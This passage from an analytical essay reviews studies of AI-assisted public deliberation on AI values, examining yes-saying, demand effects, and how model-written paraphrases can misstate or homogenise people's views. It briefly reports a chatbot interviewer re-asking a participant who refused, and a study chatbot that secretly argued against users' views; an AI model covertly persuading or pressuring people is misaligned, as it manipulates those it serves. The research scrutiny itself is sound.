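The wording of the question made a large difference to the answers. While 58% of respondents trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives, only 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than those representatives. The organisation's review of 2025 reports the 58% figure for the question about decisions, which appears to be a mistake.

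People with little access to AI were probably underrepresented, since even among rural participants in the sixth round, 38% used AI tools every day. The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a similar name but was a separate event, a meeting about governance rather than a study of opinion. It had 2,200 participants from over 100 countries in 2026, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

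A deliberative poll that Stanford University ran with Meta helps to judge whether people from different countries would move closer together if they talked, which none of the results above shows. In the poll, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed generative AI by video in 166 small groups. Stanford's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that each country had a control group, and that the attitudes of people who used AI and people who didn't grew closer.

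This is better evidence of convergence than a high approval rate. But the gap between users and non-users may come largely from unfamiliarity, which a weekend of information can reduce. A gap between, say, religious and secular participants over AI romance might not close as easily. Stanford and several companies held another forum in November 2025, and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists a sample of 503 people in India and the United States.

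### Easy agreement on words, harder choices about money

Work at Google DeepMind suggests that the form of the task can matter as much as the participants. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that discuss policy on behalf of individual people. At first, the agents represented simulated people and wrote rules for swarms of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round, because the agents already agreed, and the simulated people were easily satisfied with the text.

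The team wanted to study disagreement, so it switched to budgets. The agents now had to divide 100% of a fund among four priorities, and more for one meant less for the others. On privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. The similarity between two budgets p and q is:

similarity = 100 − ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

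Suppose Ann gives the four priorities 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and Bob gives them 10, 20, 30 and 40%. The differences add up to 80, and subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity of 60 points out of 100. Both would sign a statement that all four priorities matter, even though they rank them in opposite order.

Language models tend to be agreeable, so the simulated discussions are weak evidence about people. Anthis and colleagues then ran the budget exercise with 746 human participants, but mainly compared ways of taking part. Most people preferred joining the discussion themselves to having an agent speak for them, and they changed their policy views more when they joined. The contrast between texts and budgets would be easy to test elsewhere, for example with the peacebuilders, who agreed on an international fund to build foundations for a lasting solution, with at least 93% support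 on every side. Asking each side how to divide the money would show how much they still agree when they have to make a hard choice.

### How often the groups disagreed

The table compares the main studies. A group counts as disagreeing with an item if fewer than half of its members support it.

| Study | Sample | Task | Role of the model | Share of items on which groups disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
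| *Democratic Policy Development* | 1,500–1,600 Americans per policy | Answer open questions, then vote on a policy | Estimated votes and drafted clauses | 0 of 3 final policies |
| Konya and colleagues | About 120 peacebuilders from three sides | Answer open questions, then vote on statements | Condensed answers into statements | 0 of 10 published statements; the rest are unpublished |
| OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rank four prepared responses | Wrote the responses and applied the Spec | Not reported; the 80% is agreement with a model |
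| Hitzig and colleagues | The same people, plus 297 newcomers | Rate and write criteria | Helped select the short lists | Not reported |
| Global Dialogues | About 1,000 people per round, some 70 countries | Answer questions about attitudes | Supported facilitation and translation | Summaries give regional gaps but no share |
| Stanford's forum with Meta | 1,545 people in four countries | Discuss questions by video | Moderated the groups | No share; users and non-users moved closer |
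| Anthis and colleagues | 746 people | Divide a budget | Represented people and wrote the budget | Not applicable; no opposed groups |

The two zeros come from studies that selected for agreement, so they can't show how often the groups disagreed before the selection. OpenAI has released its data, so researchers could calculate how often participants from different countries preferred different responses. For the Konya studies, the most useful figure would be the share of the original open answers that a majority on one side supported and a majority on another rejected.

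None of these studies had participants judge which of two values is wiser. The Konya studies show which policies and demands people can accept, OpenAI's survey shows which replies they prefer, and Global Dialogues mostly records attitudes. Hitzig and colleagues' criteria resemble the attentional policies on a values card, since both list what matters in a reply. But participants rated how important each criterion was and didn't judge whether one corrected or replaced another.

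The peacebuilders did name values, and the organisers found that all three sides shared peace, equality and human life. Each side had listed these in its own dialogue, so the agreement existed before the joint dialogue. Some of the agreement also depends on broad labels. The organisers used the shared vision of "independence" to cover both an Israeli hope for two democratic countries with security and economic cooperation, and a Palestinian hope for an independent state. They would have to ask each side to judge both versions to learn whether either thinks the other's is wiser.

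## Evidence on yes-saying and demand effects

In most of these studies, participants responded to text someone else had written, such as a rule for a chatbot, a group statement, or a story about a person who supposedly became wiser. Some may have said yes regardless of the content (acquiescence) or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted (a demand effect). Either could lead people who share no values to report agreement.

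### How often people say yes regardless

Researchers measure acquiescence by asking some people whether a claim is true and others whether its opposite is true. If everyone answered by content alone, the share who accept the claim would equal the share who reject the opposite. Hill and Roberts (2022), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, tried this with 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. On all but one question, more people endorsed the claim when that meant saying yes to it than when it meant saying no to its opposite.

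Some of the gaps were large. In one survey, 64% of people said it was true that the FBI director had told Congress about new emails on Hillary Clinton's server in October 2016, but only 22% rejected the statement that he hadn't. Questions about principles had large gaps too. While 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat, only 52% disagreed that they "need not" accept one. The pattern also appeared in the 35 questions where Hill and Roberts had simply added or removed the word "not", so it isn't explained by some pairs of statements being inexact opposites.

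Most gaps are smaller. In the 2020 American survey, the average gap for questions about real and fake election news was 15 percentage points. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, repeated the survey in August 2025 with some new questions. The average gap was 12 points on the same commercial platform, but only 5 on a higher-quality panel.

Cruz and colleagues repeated the study because correcting a coding error in the 2020 data had revealed a result that contradicts decades of research. People who reported a postgraduate degree said yes most readily. The pattern appeared again on the original platform but not on the better panel. The researchers attribute it to inattentive participants and to participants who lied about their education. They also found that attention checks, questions designed to catch people who aren't reading, don't fully solve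 the problem.

The amount of yes-saying therefore depends on who takes the survey. Participants in the moral graph trial came from Prolific, which neither team used, so 5 to 15% is only a reasonable guess for them. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) reports that the bias varies across both samples and the attitudes researchers try to measure. In Hill and Roberts's surveys, it was generally larger in China, perhaps because many questions were about American rumours that people there had never heard of. If people say yes when they have no answer ready, they may do so even more when asked whether a stranger in a story has become wiser.

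On the better panel in 2025, the wording of a question seemed to matter most when people could answer "not sure". The moral graph vote gave people that option, but it may not have made their answers depend less on the wording.

### What yes-saying does to a vote

A simple model shows how this could affect the moral graph. Suppose that a share a of voters say yes to every story and the rest say yes with probability p. The expected share of yes answers is:

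yes rate = a + (1 − a)p

If a is 0.3 and the other voters are evenly split (p = 0.5), the yes rate is 65%. With 21 voters, the story would win a majority 92% of the time, even though nobody who considered it leaned either way. But 0.3 is about twice the highest average above. The table also gives results for the measured averages, again with the other voters evenly split.

| Share who always say yes | Yes rate | Chance of a majority, 15 voters | Chance of a majority, 21 voters |
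|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 58% | 59% |
| 12% | 56% | 68% | 71% |
| 15% | 57.5% | 72% | 76% |
| 30% | 65% | 89% | 92% |

At the measured averages, yes-saying would make a story with no real support more likely to become an arrow, but many such stories would still fail. If participants had no considered opinion about any story, each story had 15 votes and *a* were 0.15, GPT-4 would have needed to write about 138 stories to get the graph's 100 arrows, and the other 38 would have failed to win a majority. Readers would have a good idea of whether this happened if the organisers published the number of stories that failed.

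The same formula can estimate what the other voters thought:

p = (yes rate − a) / (1 − a)

For example, if participants said yes to 80% of the stories and 15% of participants said yes automatically (a = 0.15), the others would have said yes 76% of the time. Yes-saying therefore changes high approval rates very little. If everyone else was evenly split, 78% of participants would have had to say yes automatically for 89% to accept their value's place in the graph. No study above found an average close to that. These participants probably did accept the placement, but it is unclear what accepting it meant.

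Yes-saying is more likely to change the result of a close vote, especially when a study looks for agreement between parties. Suppose 42% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats would call a value wiser after considering it. If 15% of each party always say yes, the observed rates are 51% and 68%. A majority of each party then appears to support the value, even though the parties disagree.

Hill and Roberts also found more yes-saying among very conservative and very liberal people than among those with weaker views. This would raise both parties' yes rates. However, some of the evidence comes from the platform that produced the misleading education result, so the finding needs to be checked on a better panel.

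### Telling each story in both directions

If some voters read the story about discipline and curiosity and others read its reverse, researchers can also measure a. People who always say yes would do so for either story. If every answer is yes or no, and the other voters think exactly one of the values is wiser, they say yes to the original with probability p and to the reversed story with probability 1 − p. The two yes rates then add up to:

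[a + (1 − a)p] + [a + (1 − a)(1 − p)] = 1 + a

The share of voters who would say yes to both versions, a, is the sum of the two yes rates minus one. If 75% say yes to the original story and 40% to the reversed one, a is 0.15. The share of the other voters who favor the original, p, is then about 0.71, so the arrow should stay. If 65% say yes to each, a is 0.3 and the other voters are evenly split, so the arrow should go.

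This calculation goes wrong if some people think neither value is wiser. They would say no to both stories, which lowers the sum and hides the yes-saying. If a is 0.15 and a fifth of the other voters think neither is wiser, the yes rates add up to only 0.98, as if nobody were saying yes automatically. Researchers can fix this by offering "neither" as a separate answer, then adding to the sum the share of people who choose it or are unsure, before subtracting one. The organisers have described two sets of answers, and only the set in the 2023 report included something similar.

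A high sum can have causes other than habit. Some readers may find whichever story they read convincing. Others may believe that a strict parent and an easygoing one each have something to learn from the other. The cause doesn't matter for drawing an arrow, because people who would call either move a gain in wisdom provide no evidence that curiosity is the wiser value.

Running the same test with the cards alone would show how much the stories persuade people. If the sum minus one is 0.1 with the cards alone and 0.3 with the stories, the stories account for the other 0.2.

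Klingefjord and colleagues do not report a run with reversed stories. Reversing half the stories would have required no extra participants and given them about 750 votes in each direction. That is enough to estimate the average value of *a* to within about five percentage points, though the estimate would be slightly less precise because each person cast three votes.

Researchers could also stop asking yes-or-no questions. The American National Election Studies, a long-running series of surveys, has shown people a claim and its opposite and asked which is more likely to be true. Cruz and colleagues think such approaches are better in most cases. Surveys can also offer answers that fit the question, so that people rate their health from excellent to poor instead of saying whether they agree that it is excellent. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) noted in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree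 Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* that researchers had documented acquiescence for more than fifty years but paid remarkably little attention to this alternative. However, Hill and Roberts tried a multiple-choice format in their own surveys and found no evidence that it was better.

In the model, asking participants to choose between two cards would greatly reduce the effect of yes-saying. People who would have said yes to anything would have to pick a card, and if they picked at random, an evenly split vote would come out at 50% instead of 65%. Some will pick whichever card comes first, so the order should vary between participants.

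### Guessing what the researchers want

Concern about demand effects comes from laboratory psychology, where participants may try to be good subjects by confirming the researcher's theory. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether this happens online. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some participants what the researchers expected. In one, people chose between news articles from different outlets. Some read that the researchers expected them to prefer outlets friendly to their own party, and others read the opposite.

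Neither message changed the results, perhaps partly because many participants weren't paying attention. Only a third could pick the correct hypothesis from a list without a hint, and many still couldn't after reading one. But on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, offering a 25-cent bonus for confirming the hypothesis increased the measured effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment on support for military action. The same offer had no detectable effect on participants from another survey company.

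de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately pushed participants in opposite directions. They told some people that they expected them to give, work or invest more than usual, and told others that they expected less. If any hidden pressure in an ordinary experiment is weaker than these messages, the answers people would give without pressure must lie somewhere between the two results.

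In 11 standard tasks with about 19,000 people, researchers told some participants that they were expected to do more and others that they were expected to do less. The gap between the two groups' results averaged 0.13 standard deviations. It was close to zero for a task requiring effort without pay, and largest, at 0.29, for people deciding how to respond to someone who had trusted them with money. When the researchers instead told people "You will do us a favor" if they did more, or less, the average gap grew to 0.6. On a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, 0.13 standard deviations is 6 or 7 percentage points and 0.6 is 30 points. Evidently, people can respond strongly to a request for a particular answer, but they respond only slightly to a statement of what researchers expect.

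Mummolo and Peterson tested whether knowing the hypothesis changed the difference between two groups, so they would have missed an effect that made both groups say yes more often by the same amount. De Quidt and colleagues measured changes in the answers themselves. The moral graph depends on the share of people who say yes, with no comparison group, so de Quidt and colleagues' bounds are more relevant to it than Mummolo and Peterson's finding of no effect.

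More recent evidence is mostly reassuring. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, studied 2,254 people on Prolific. One experiment used a moral dilemma and another tried to change attitudes towards a group. Participants who learned the hypothesis believed the researchers were testing it, but the researchers found no evidence that they answered differently. In their review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) also conclude that the likely impact is limited.

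*The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) reports on whether a dishonest researcher could get a false result by putting strong pressure on participants. The pressure never reversed a real effect, but in online samples it sometimes created an apparent effect where no real one existed. False effects are the main concern for the moral graph, because they would produce arrows between values that participants don't really rank.

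The stories make it easy to guess which answer the researchers hope for. In the published curiosity story, the narrator explains what the new value taught them, and the next question is whether they became wiser. In an ordinary survey experiment, by contrast, a participant sees only one version of the material and has to imagine the others to work out the hypothesis. Even so, the Prolific experiments suggest that people can know what researchers expect without acting on it.

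Demand effects are harder to judge in interviews. Mummolo and Peterson point out that in laboratories these effects come mainly from subtle cues given by researchers who deal with participants in person, and that online surveys remove this contact. A chatbot that thanks people, praises their thoughtfulness and asks follow-up questions may bring some of it back. When the participant with the "Religious Adherence" card said no, the chatbot rephrased its question and asked again, which was a fairly clear cue to say yes.

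Participants in the experiments above read instructions and didn't talk to a chatbot, so the results can't show how strong such cues are. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to an interviewer that accepts the first refusal and revises the card, or to one that asks again about the same card. If many more people accept the unrevised card after the second request than accept a revised one, repeated asking accounts for some of the acceptances.

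### Which results depend on a yes

Rankings are much less exposed to yes-saying than votes for or against a single item. A person who likes everything still has to put one statement first, and adding a point to every rating doesn't change the order. The main comparisons in the Habermas Machine experiments were of this kind, including those in which people preferred the machine's statements to human mediators' and revised statements to initial ones. OpenAI's survey, in which people ranked four responses, has the same advantage. Rankings don't rule out demand effects, though. Habermas Machine participants who had just written critiques could easily guess which of two statements was supposed to be better.

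The overall level of endorsement in the Habermas Machine experiments is more vulnerable to yes-saying because participants rated how far they agreed with each statement. The measurements of opinion change are also more vulnerable, since participants reported their agreement with a position before and after discussion. In the virtual citizens' assembly, support rose on all five questions where views seemed to move in a common direction. This could happen without any learning if tired people say yes more readily at the end of an hour.

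But yes-saying would have had to increase a great deal to explain the whole change. About a fifth of participants would have had to start saying yes automatically during the session to raise support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%. Raising support for reducing the prison population from 60% to 75% would have required more than a third to do so. Views on Brexit, which people were asked about in the same sessions, also stayed the same. Yes-saying may have added a few points, and reversing the position for half the groups would show how many.

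Yes-saying could also have affected the public vote on rules for Anthropic's chatbot, because participants clicked agree, disagree or pass on one statement at a time. But the statement with the lowest group-aware consensus score got only 0.04, so at least one of the two opinion groups must have supported it no more than about 20% of the time. People who always click agree would have supported it too, so they can't have made up more than about a fifth of that group.

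Yes-saying matters less near the constitution's cut-off than in a close vote. If 12% of people in each group always agree, a statement that 83% of the others support ends up with 85%, just enough to qualify. Yes-saying could have determined whether some borderline principles were included, but it can't explain why most statements had broad support.

The process didn't pair statements with their opposites, but the two seed statements on the common good and individual liberty are close to opposites. Researchers could roughly estimate yes-saying by adding up the agreement rates for these two, although people who reject both would make the estimate too low.

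The 2023 dialogue on vaccines provides a similar accidental test, because relying on official health sources and avoiding the topic each had an estimated 55% support. These add up to 110%, so the formula for reversed stories gives a = 0.1, which is within the range that Cruz and colleagues measured. But some participants may have sincerely found both policies acceptable.

Of these results, the wisdom votes are the most vulnerable to yes-saying and demand effects, because every story suggested that yes was correct and a simple majority was enough. The best evidence in the trial against pure yes-saying is that participants left out most of the cards when choosing values for a wise reply. But a participant who wasn't paying much attention could leave out a card by doing nothing, whereas saying yes to a story took no more effort than saying no.

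The trial's own data could provide stronger evidence. People who always say yes would support even the least popular story, so their share can't be higher than that story's yes rate. The same reasoning applies to the chatbot rules. Each story got only about 15 votes, so one low result could be luck. It would be safer to use half of the votes to pick out the least popular stories, then calculate their combined yes rate in the other half. If that rate were 20%, most participants must have been reading the stories and rejecting some of them.

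## Experiments on model-written paraphrase

People can approve a text that misstates their views even when they read it carefully and aren't trying to please anyone. The moral graph trial relied on participants to approve their own cards, and 95% felt well represented by them. A Habermas Machine statement restates the views of a whole group at once. Psychologists have tested how readily people accept descriptions of themselves since the 1940s, and have found that people will approve texts that are generic or even the opposite of what they said.

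### A description that fits everyone

Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and hopes. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches were identical. Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from an astrology book, among them "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

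Of the 39 students, 34 gave the sketch 4 or 5 out of 5 for how well it revealed their basic characteristics. *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985), a review that uses the other common name for the Forer effect, puts the average at 4.3. The students marked about 10 of the 13 statements as true. One student accepted only five and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the questionnaire it was supposedly based on a 4.

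In Forer's class, 87% of students approved a text that contained no information about them as individuals. The 95% approval rate for values cards is therefore weak evidence that the interviews captured anything particular to each person. The cards did have some advantages over Forer's sketch, because participants had just discussed a specific message and could ask for changes, while Forer's students had only their teacher's word that the sketch was theirs.

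Forer's statements were true too, since most people are, for example, critical of themselves. He called such statements universally valid, meaning they are true of a person but don't distinguish her from anyone else. The moral graph needs values that many people share, so it isn't a problem if a card fits many people. But if a card fits nearly everyone, a Republican and a Democrat who both accept it may have no more in common than any two strangers.

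Forer also concluded that overall ratings mislead more than ratings of single statements. Of his 39 students, 38 accepted the statement about self-criticism, but only 12 accepted one about unrealistic aspirations. The moral graph survey asked about the card as a whole. Separate questions about each attentional policy might have exposed items that GPT-4 had added.

### Defending the opposite view

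People can also accept a restatement that contradicts them. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles, and half rated statements about Swedish controversies of the time, such as whether it is wrong to shelter immigrants whom the government has ordered to leave.

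The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers. A hidden strip of paper had reversed two of the statements but left the ratings in place, so someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that it should be allowed to. The experimenter repeated the reversed view as a question beginning "so you do agree that", much as an interviewer would to check a summary.

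Participants corrected only 47% of the reversed statements, even counting cases where they said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Most participants (69%) accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and unanimously judged that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once. The average undetected reversal moved a rating by 4.4 points, and participants missed almost a third of the reversals of their most extreme ratings. Those who described their moral convictions as strong were no better at noticing reversals than the rest.

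Psychologists call this choice blindness. Hall and colleagues suggest that people may be more open to change on hard questions than they appear, but don't conclude that the original opinions were unreal. Their participants had good reason to trust what looked like their own marks on a form, whereas everyone knew that a chatbot had written the values cards. But a paraphrase rarely reverses a view, and smaller changes, such as a dropped condition or a softened claim, are harder to notice.

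Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the swap with AI-written text on Prolific, where the moral graph participants were also recruited. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot answers, then explained each choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. Some of their explanations fitted the answer they had chosen, so a few people may have partly noticed a swap without reporting it. They also probably cared less about these answers than Hall's participants did about immigration; one answer explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The 53% that Hall and colleagues found is the better guide for statements of people's own values.

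Participants in both experiments had seen the original, but moral graph participants whose draft cards were merged into existing ones had not, so they could compare the card only with their memory of what they had said.

### How a narrow vocabulary merges views

Language models tend to express fewer values than people do. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 real dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, along with about 52,000 verdicts and reasons from other users. They had language models judge the same dilemmas, then sorted the values in both sets of reasons into 60 categories. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values were in both top tens. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

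These figures give a rough idea of how often two views would match by chance. The probability that two randomly chosen mentions name the same value is the sum of the squared shares:

P(match) = p₁² + p₂² + … + p₆₀²

The rate of chance matches is about 10% for the models and between 2% and 3% for people. If models wrote everyone's reasons in the models' usual vocabulary, chance matches would be about four times as common, even though nobody's values had changed.

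One of the researchers' examples shows how a paraphrase could merge opposed views. Someone with two children asks whether it is okay not to pay for a brother's graduate school. One person answers that refusing is wrong because family comes first, and another answers that refusing is right because the duty to one's children is greater. Suppose a model restates both answers as "attention to what family members need from one another". Both people could honestly approve, since both were thinking about family duty, but the restatement leaves out their disagreement about which relatives come first.

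The new wording would also bring the two views closer together in an embedding, so a system that merges similar cards might well give both people the same card. The graph would then record a shared value for two people who reached opposite verdicts. A group statement can include a sentence about family duty without a merging step, and a system that selects drafts by predicted approval would tend to favour drafts that contain it.

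Models matched the forum's verdicts well when users were nearly unanimous, but on the most evenly split dilemmas, even the best method misjudged the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable by about 30 percentage points. The moral graph and the Habermas Machine were built for disputed questions. However, these models were giving their own opinions, whereas a model that restates an interview can draw on the participant's words. Better instructions can also help. Russo and colleagues increased the diversity of the models' values by 13% by giving them values that people often mention on the topic.

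Models may also favour one side's vocabulary. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models rate the wrongness of actions in 116 short scenes, then compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. The scenes were based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral intuitions into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. American liberals give most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the foundations more evenly. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. For nearly all developers, the more capable models were further from the human average.

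Nobody has shown that this lean affects paraphrases, but if it does, a model might paraphrase a conservative's concern about sanctity as a concern about care, which is probably how it would paraphrase a liberal's view anyway. The one published interview is partial evidence against such an effect, since the "Religious Adherence" card included a sense of loyalty that the participant had never mentioned. Kirgis calls his results preliminary because they rest on few questions and a single human sample.

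### Writing help that people prefer to their own words

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is a much closer test of paraphrase. In the study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote a version from each person's notes, full paragraph or rating of the proposal, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them.

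Writers preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. They edited it only 23% of the time, usually lightly. Yet writers seemed to readers more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100), more optimistic (9.6) and more extreme in their politics (4.5) with AI help than in their own text.

They also seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers rated. AI help made the least confident writers seem 18 points more confident but hardly affected those who already sounded confident. A hesitant supporter of a policy and a firm one could therefore end up with similar paragraphs.

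AI help made political opponents' positions seem more extreme even as it made their tone more uniform, so the uniformity doesn't mean that opponents look closer. A values card describes what matters to a person and leaves out their position, so it could keep the uniformity without the added extremity. Interviews may reduce the distortion, because it was about half as large when the model had a full paragraph to rewrite as when it had only a numerical rating.

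Warning writers about these distortions did not change how often they edited or which version they preferred. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers generated several drafts and picked the one whose position was predicted to be closest in strength to the writer's own. This cut the added extremity by more than half, but writers preferred the AI version in 49% of cases, down from 59%. The drafts also sounded less clear and confident, which probably explains the drop. People evidently approve a paraphrase partly because it reads well, so they can be less likely to approve a more accurate one.

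On *HABERMOLT*, a public website modelled partly on the Habermas Machine, an AI agent interviews a user, stores notes about her, and then writes opinions and ranks statements for her in discussions she doesn't attend. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to measure how similar the opinions within each discussion were, with 1 as the highest possible similarity. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed the user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words.

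Agents with longer profiles of their users wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions just as similar (0.747). Low and colleagues suspect that the models' own default views influenced the opinions. The comparison is only suggestive, because it includes just 33 opinions from topic interviews, and the users who did an interview may have had more distinctive views to begin with. Still, it supports the decision to interview moral graph participants about a particular message.

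Users could correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of the 91 who submitted opinions through the site's own agents ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have checked the opinions.

### How much a conversation can change

A paraphrase could also be accurate but describe a view that the conversation created. The size of that risk depends on the kind of conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, it had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted opinion by 21 points.

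The moral graph interview resembles the second kind in being a single conversation focused on a disputed subject, but GPT-4 was instructed to ask questions, not to argue. Whether that makes the interview safe depends on what makes an AI persuasive. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that an AI that only gave people relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much as one that was trying to persuade them. An AI that had to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments did much worse. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, analysed almost 19,000 conversations and attributed the AI's advantage over champion debaters and other skilled persuaders mainly to how quickly it supplied information. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed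 and length.

An interviewer that offers few facts is therefore unlikely to have changed many opinions about abortion. Transition stories and group statements carry more risk of changing opinions because they give reasons, and their style may add a little to that risk. In another of Röttger and colleagues' experiments, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than paragraphs people had written alone. The difference was 2.9 points where the AI had most changed the impression of the writer, and close to zero where it had changed that impression little.

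However, all of these studies measured opinions about policies or facts, whereas a values card describes what someone cares about. Hall's participants changed sides without hearing any argument, because they supplied the arguments themselves. An interviewer could have the same effect by asking people to explain a value they have just been offered.

### When a paraphrase improves on the original

Defenders of these methods can reasonably reply that people often struggle to say what they mean, and a listener who finds the right words can help them recognise a view they already held. Röttger's writers had finished their own paragraphs before they saw the AI's, so they weren't choosing it just to save effort, and many said it expressed their opinion better. A person who began with a slogan has even more to gain from help. If she reads the card and thinks it says what she meant, she is usually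 the best judge of whether it does.

Participants in the main studies could also ask for changes or write critiques. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people noticed whether a statement took account of what they had written, so they weren't approving it only because it would have suited anyone, like Forer's personality sketch.

The moral graph trial had no comparable check. The low rates of editing in the newer studies suggest that the right to request changes protects people less than it seems to, especially against omissions, because readers notice a wrong sentence more easily than a missing one. The reply therefore shows that approval can be well founded, but experiments would be needed to show how often it is.

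### Telling one's own card from the others

Forer argued that confirmation counts as evidence only if it distinguishes between people. He pointed out that matching studies, in which judges try to pair descriptions with the right people, had supported some of the conclusions that trained clinicians drew from personality tests but not those of handwriting analysts. The same approach would work for values cards. Each participant would see her own card among, say, three from other people who discussed the same message, and pick the one that best describes what she said.

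Some people would guess correctly, so the score needs adjusting. With k cards on display, the share r who truly recognise their own is:

r = (share correct − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

If 55% of participants choose correctly from four cards, r is 0.40, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points for 200 participants. If 95% of the same people had approved their cards, more than half would have approved a text that they couldn't tell from a stranger's. The researchers could then no longer treat a participant's card as a record of what she in particular had said, though the card could still be true of her, since a person can hold all four values.

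The foils have to be similar to the participant's own card, or the test is too easy. An editor should reword all the cards first, so that nobody recognises a phrase from ten minutes earlier. A useful foil would be the participant's own card with a missing claim put back, such as a condition that the value applies only to fellow Christians. If most people chose that version, the original card was acceptable but incomplete.

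In a second test a week later, participants would describe in their own words what matters in the case, without seeing the card again. Raters would compare this answer with the card and with what the participant wrote before the interview. If the answer resembles only the earlier writing, the participant accepted the card without adopting what it says. If it resembles only the card, the interview either clarified the participant's view or replaced it. To tell which, researchers could change one attentional policy on some cards before participants approve them, and explain the change at the end of the study. If participants repeat the changed policy a week later as often as the genuine ones, they are absorbing whatever they read.

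Finally, several models could write cards from the same interviews. If a Republican and a Democrat are grouped together using one model's cards but not another's, their agreement depends on the choice of model. That choice can affect outcomes as well as wording. Anthis and colleagues ran nearly 6,000 simulated budget discussions, in which agents built on Claude Opus 5 pulled the group's decision further towards the people they represented than agents built on four other models did.

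Agreement between models wouldn't be enough, however, because they may share the same faults. The three models that Röttger and colleagues tested never distorted a quality in significantly opposite directions. The comparison should therefore include cards written by people who have read the interviews. If these writers produced 200 values from the original transcripts instead of 85, and participants recognised their cards more reliably, much of the overlap between opponents would have come from GPT-4's vocabulary.

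## Whether agreement on principles carries over to cases

A chatbot has to give the Christian girl a specific reply, and people who agree on what it should consider may still want different replies. Even if every values card recorded its author's view perfectly, agreement on the cards would be little help in choosing a reply unless people who share a card also tend to want the same one.

### Why general wording attracts agreement

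People may support a general principle because they like one of several possible readings of it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that vague drafting likewise helps laws pass, because each legislator can vote for the meaning she prefers.

Suppose a principle has m possible readings, each person accepts any given reading with probability q, and she supports the principle if she accepts at least one of them. If the readings are independent, the expected support is:

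support = 1 − (1 − q)^m

If half of people accept each reading (q = 0.5), support for the principle rises from 50% with one reading to 88% with three and 97% with five. With three readings, about a quarter of the pairs of people who both support the principle accept no reading in common.

The model depends on people reading principles generously. Someone who rejects a principle because of its worst reading will like it less as it becomes vaguer. Generality also doesn't help if a principle ranks one good above another, as the failed statements about the common good and individual liberty did in the vote on rules for Anthropic's chatbot.

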